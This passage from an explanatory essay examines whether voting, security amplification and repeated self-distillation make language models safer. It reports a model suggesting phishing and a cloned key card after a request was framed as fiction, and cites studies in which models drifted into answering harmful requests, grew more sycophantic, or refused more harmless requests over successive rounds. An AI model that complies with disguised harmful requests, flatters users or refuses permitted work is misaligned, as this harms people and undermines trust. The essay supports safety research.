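Voting can also offset the errors that come from splitting up a task. If three copies vote on each of the ten smaller answers, the chance of at least one bad part falls from 9.6% to 0.3%. But in this example, the full answer is more reliable than a single copy's only if each copy fails less than about 3.5% of the time, because above that rate splitting adds more errors than voting removes.

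Most replies are harder to vote on than a choice between refusing and complying. In Christiano's full proposal, three copies discuss the task, each suggest an action, and then vote on which suggestions they approve of. This works only if the good copies can recognise good suggestions. If a model picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one, and the copies can't tell which is which, voting can't push the failure rate below 1%. A bad copy that is much more capable than the others could also talk them into a mistake. On longer tasks, the copies may have to commit to one copy's plan early on and keep following it even if that copy later fails.

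Voting would probably help with plain requests, since repeated sampling showed that most of Llama-3.1-8B's failures on them were occasional. It wouldn't help much against jailbreaks that work reliably, because they would work on most of the copies.

### Requests that fool every copy

Security amplification is meant to deal with reliable jailbreaks. Christiano proposed dividing the input among many copies of the model so that no copy has to handle all of it directly. If a user asks how to commit a burglary as part of a novel, one copy might extract the action the user wants explained. Another copy, which never sees the story, would judge whether explaining that action helps someone break into a house. An attacker would then need a story that still misleads the system after other copies have divided it up.

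This resembles training a student on a disguised request while the teacher sees the plain one, except that copies of the model have to find the plain version themselves. The method might therefore also work on disguises nobody has anticipated.

Dividing the input among copies of the model might not work if the harm is visible only in the whole request. One copy could see an innocent question about window latches, another about police patrols, and another about a neighbour's holiday dates. A persuasive argument is also hard to divide, because at some point a copy has to judge whether the argument is sound. Christiano first described this way of dividing the input in 2016 and later added that it can't work on its own, though he still considered the general approach plausible.

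He also noted that it would remove only weaknesses that come from the original teacher, leaving any that training introduces. The OPSA student's new vulnerability to GCG is an example.

In EOPSA, Liu and colleagues take a small step in this direction by prompting the teacher to identify the "core intent" of a request before refusing it. In one example, a user asks how to obtain the floor plan of a secure building without permission and says the building is fictitious. The starting Qwen3-1.7B model reasons that a fictional building makes the request acceptable and suggests phishing and a cloned key card. The trained student identifies unauthorised access as the core intent and refuses. But the prompt also stated that every such request was harmful, so the teacher never had to recognise a disguised harmful request without help.

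### Do small flaws compound?

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a long critique of iterated amplification, and Christiano replied to it point by point.

Yudkowsky argued that a system made of safe parts can still be unsafe. If thousands of honest people each carried out one step of a computer program by hand, none of them could see what the program does, so their honesty would not affect whether it is harmful. A large team of model copies could be in the same position.

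Christiano agreed that combining safe parts is not enough. In his view, danger comes from particular kinds of optimization, in which a system searches for whatever achieves a result. He hoped to start with weak agents that don't do this, combine them without introducing it, and repeat. The disagreement is largely about whether difficult work can be split into pieces that the workers understand, and Christiano wanted to settle it by experiment. The 2018 toy problems don't settle it, because researchers supplied the splits.

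Yudkowsky's other main objection was that real imitations are imperfect. He granted that a perfect copy of a trustworthy person would be trustworthy, and saw this as the most interesting part of the proposal. But it isn't clear how quickly that guarantee weakens as the copies get worse, especially when later models imitate teams of earlier ones. A copy that people can't tell from the original might still have any fault they can't detect.

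Christiano replied that he neither expected nor relied on perfect imitation. He hoped that a smarter overseer, built from the previous round's models, could inspect the new model's reasoning, and that other methods could find situations where the new model would fail badly. Imperfect copies might then make many mistakes without becoming dangerous. He accepted that both tasks were hard and said he would largely give up on the approach if either proved impossible.

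Self-distillation avoids part of this problem because the student starts as an exact copy of its teacher's weights. But flaws can build up over several rounds. As in the earlier example, a KL divergence of 0.02 over the whole reply lets the student's refusal rate differ from its teacher's by up to 10 percentage points. If each student becomes the next teacher, five such gaps in the same direction could add up to 50 points. With a frozen teacher, a final divergence of 0.02 would limit the gap to 10 points, however long the training lasted. Subliminal learning also shows that Yudkowsky's concern about undetected faults is realistic, since a preference can pass to a student through text in which no reader would notice it.

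Yudkowsky also asked what would keep the process from going wrong without an outside score. A Go program that only refines its own evaluation of a position will settle on an evaluation that may be wrong. Christiano answered that amplification can do no better than a person who thinks for a very long time, but he expected that to be good enough.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies models that repeatedly train on their own judgements of their replies. It proves that enough rounds can overcome a poor starting model, provided the model can represent the ideal result. However, the guarantee concerns how much probability the final model gives to "its own optimal response," which need not be safe. If a model's judgement favours answering requests for burglary advice framed as part of a novel, repetition would make it answer them more reliably.

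### Giving the student the prompt again

The simplest way to repeat context distillation is to put the same safety prompt in front of the trained student and use the result as the next teacher. A small calculation shows what this could do. Suppose the prompt always multiplies the odds of refusal by the same factor $r$, and each student matches its teacher exactly. If the starting model refuses with probability $p_0$, then after $n$ rounds

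$$\frac{p_n}{1-p_n}=r^n\,\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

In the burglary example, the prompt raises the refusal rate from 20% to 95%, so $r$ is 76. A second round would raise the refusal rate to 99.9%, above the first teacher's 95%.

The prompt's side effects would grow in the same way. Suppose the model refuses a harmless question 1% of the time without the prompt and 3% of the time with it. The student would then refuse it 3% of the time after one round, 9% after two, 22% after three and 47% after four. In practice, the prompt probably has less effect on a student that has already absorbed it, so the safety gains and the side effects should both grow more slowly. In adversarial self-distillation, models similarly became much harder to attack over several rounds but also refused far more harmless requests.

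Liu and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B to compare a frozen teacher with one that was updated to the student's current weights every 100 steps. They left out their length limit and word filter in both cases. Updating the teacher raised the average defense rate, the share of harmful requests handled safely, from 83.5% to 91.6%. The table shows these results as attack success rates and adds the full method with a frozen teacher.

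| Teacher | Attack success, average | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Reasoning, average | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 16.5% | 26.0% | 60.5% | 31.1% |
| Refreshed every 100 steps | 8.4% | 14.8% | 55.4% | 25.9% |
| Frozen, with length limit and filter | 8.9% | 12.0% | 61.7% | 33.7% |

This is direct evidence that a second round can add safety. The student of the refreshed teacher also did better than the original prompted teacher, whose average attack success rate was about 19% by the earlier estimate. The student stopped every attack on HarmBench.

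But the model got worse on all four reasoning tests, dropping more than five points on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Liu and colleagues attribute this to "distributional drift", meaning the model moves further from its original behavior with each refresh. The length limit and word filter, which improve the choice of what to imitate, made this model almost as safe as adding a round did. They did so with a frozen teacher and little loss of reasoning.

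The experiment is also small. The team's main runs lasted 200 steps, and if this one did too, the teacher changed only once before training ended. The comparison doesn't include refusals of harmless requests, so a general increase in caution could explain part of the gain.

Results with other refreshed teachers have varied. Students trained with a slowly changing teacher in *PolicyAlign* outperformed the original prompted model, while a faster-changing teacher in Qin and colleagues' multilingual experiments left Qwen3 less safe than before training. The speed of the refresh may matter, but the experiments also used different models, prompts and tasks.

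### When harmless feedback makes a model unsafe

The strongest warning about repetition comes from *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026), in which the teacher's extra context had nothing to do with safety. The study trained two 14-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Phi-4, on 20 harmful requests. Both models initially refused or safely answered all 20. The teacher, which changed after every training step, was the current model with a short added cue, such as "Excellent" or "I like Owls".

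The cues looked safe because adding them to a request either lowered the starting model's compliance or left it about the same. Yet after repeated off-policy training with "Excellent", the share of SORRY-Bench requests that the models answered rose from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 and from 26% to 94% for Phi-4. None of these requests appeared in the training set. On-policy training raised compliance less, but Qwen3 still answered 73% of the requests after training with "I like Owls".

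The fixed-factor calculation doesn't explain this result, because if a cue always lowered the odds of compliance, repetition would make the model safer. The cue's effect must therefore have changed as the model changed, or training on a few replies must have altered the model's behavior elsewhere. For instance, praise might first make refusals friendlier and later make a friendlier model more willing to help, though this is only a guess. Either way, testing a prompt on the starting model doesn't show what the prompt will do after many rounds.

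Abdel Sadek and colleagues also replaced the fixed cue with feedback from a simulated user, either enthusiastic or practical. They instructed both users to accept refusals. After an early refusal, the enthusiastic user thanked the model for its clear and firm response. Compliance on SORRY-Bench still rose from 31% to as much as 64% off-policy and 55% on-policy.

The damage didn't require harmful training requests either. Randomly generated harmless requests didn't cause it, but the team used gradients to predict which harmless requests would push the model towards unsafe answers. Training on these alone raised Qwen3's compliance to 83%. An ordinary developer is unlikely to pick such a set by accident. However, mixing random harmless requests with the 20 harmful ones didn't prevent the damage.

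The problem grew worse with model size in tests from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. Scores on maths and instruction-following held steady, so a developer who monitored only general ability would have missed it. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, safety improved but reasoning got worse. A developer who repeats distillation therefore needs to check both safety and general ability after every round.

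The cue "Do not help with my request" is the closest to a safety prompt. It lowered compliance in some cases and left it about level in others, which is reassuring but also suggests that repeating an explicit instruction to refuse doesn't always make a model safer. The results for both this cue and the harmless cues are harder to interpret because the team reported the epoch with the highest harmfulness scores on validation data. If they did the same for this cue, the results could hide an improvement at other points in training. The figures for the harmless cues show the models at their worst, and they may have been safer at other times.

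### Copying without a better teacher

These experiments add something to the teacher's context in every round. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) instead tested models that only imitate their predecessors. They gave models one of seven traits, including sycophancy, misalignment and a superstitious belief in luck. Each model then wrote training data for the next, without a prompt asking for the trait. In the main experiments, every new model started from the original weights, so only the text passed from one generation to the next.

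The traits mostly faded or stayed the same. With enough data, one trait remained at roughly the same strength for 20 cycles. The team counted a trait as amplified if, in the fourth cycle or later, its score rose at least 15 points out of 100 above that of the first model with the trait. This happened in only 12 of 270 trials in which the models wrote documents instead of chat replies.

The cases of amplification were also hard to reproduce. The team took one chat model whose belief in luck had grown stronger and repeated the later cycles ten times with different random seeds. The increase never recurred. An increase in sycophancy recurred in five of ten repeats, but in none when the team also retrained the first model.

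For context distillation, this suggests that a second round of imitation adds little unless something makes the teacher safer than the last student. Without a prompt, a vote or a judge, imitation mostly preserves the model's existing traits or gradually loses them. The tests measured traits other than refusal and used 12 questions each, so the results are only a rough guide to safety training.

Preference training, by contrast, reliably strengthened traits from cycle to cycle, in some runs until they reached an extreme. The team used DPO to train each model to favour its predecessor's replies over the original model's, and carried the weights forward each time. The growth fits DPO's tendency, described earlier, to push a model past its teacher. A developer might use this method to strengthen a safe trait, but sycophancy could grow in the same way if users tend to prefer agreeable replies.

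Stronger traits usually made the writing worse. One model with a growing belief in luck eventually produced mostly strings of emojis. In the DPO runs, a judge still rated the text fairly coherent, but sentences were much shorter by the fourth cycle. Roe and colleagues also review earlier work on model collapse, the loss of quality and diversity that occurs when a model is repeatedly trained on its own output. Mixing in real data can prevent it. A safety-trained model that loses diversity could stop giving careful answers to sensitive questions but keep giving short refusals.

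The team measured diversity by how widely the DPO models spread their probability across possible continuations. Diversity first grew along with the trait, and it shrank in the runs where coherence broke down. A developer who looked only for falling diversity could therefore miss a trait that was becoming stronger.

When the team restarted DPO from the original model in every cycle, most of the amplification disappeared. It remained only with a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and even then the trait stopped growing after the second cycle. Restarting could also limit drift in repeated context distillation. The latest student, given the safety prompt, would write or grade the training replies, and a fresh copy of the original model would learn from them. The new student would inherit none of the weight changes from earlier rounds, so any gain in safety would have to come through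 those replies or grades.
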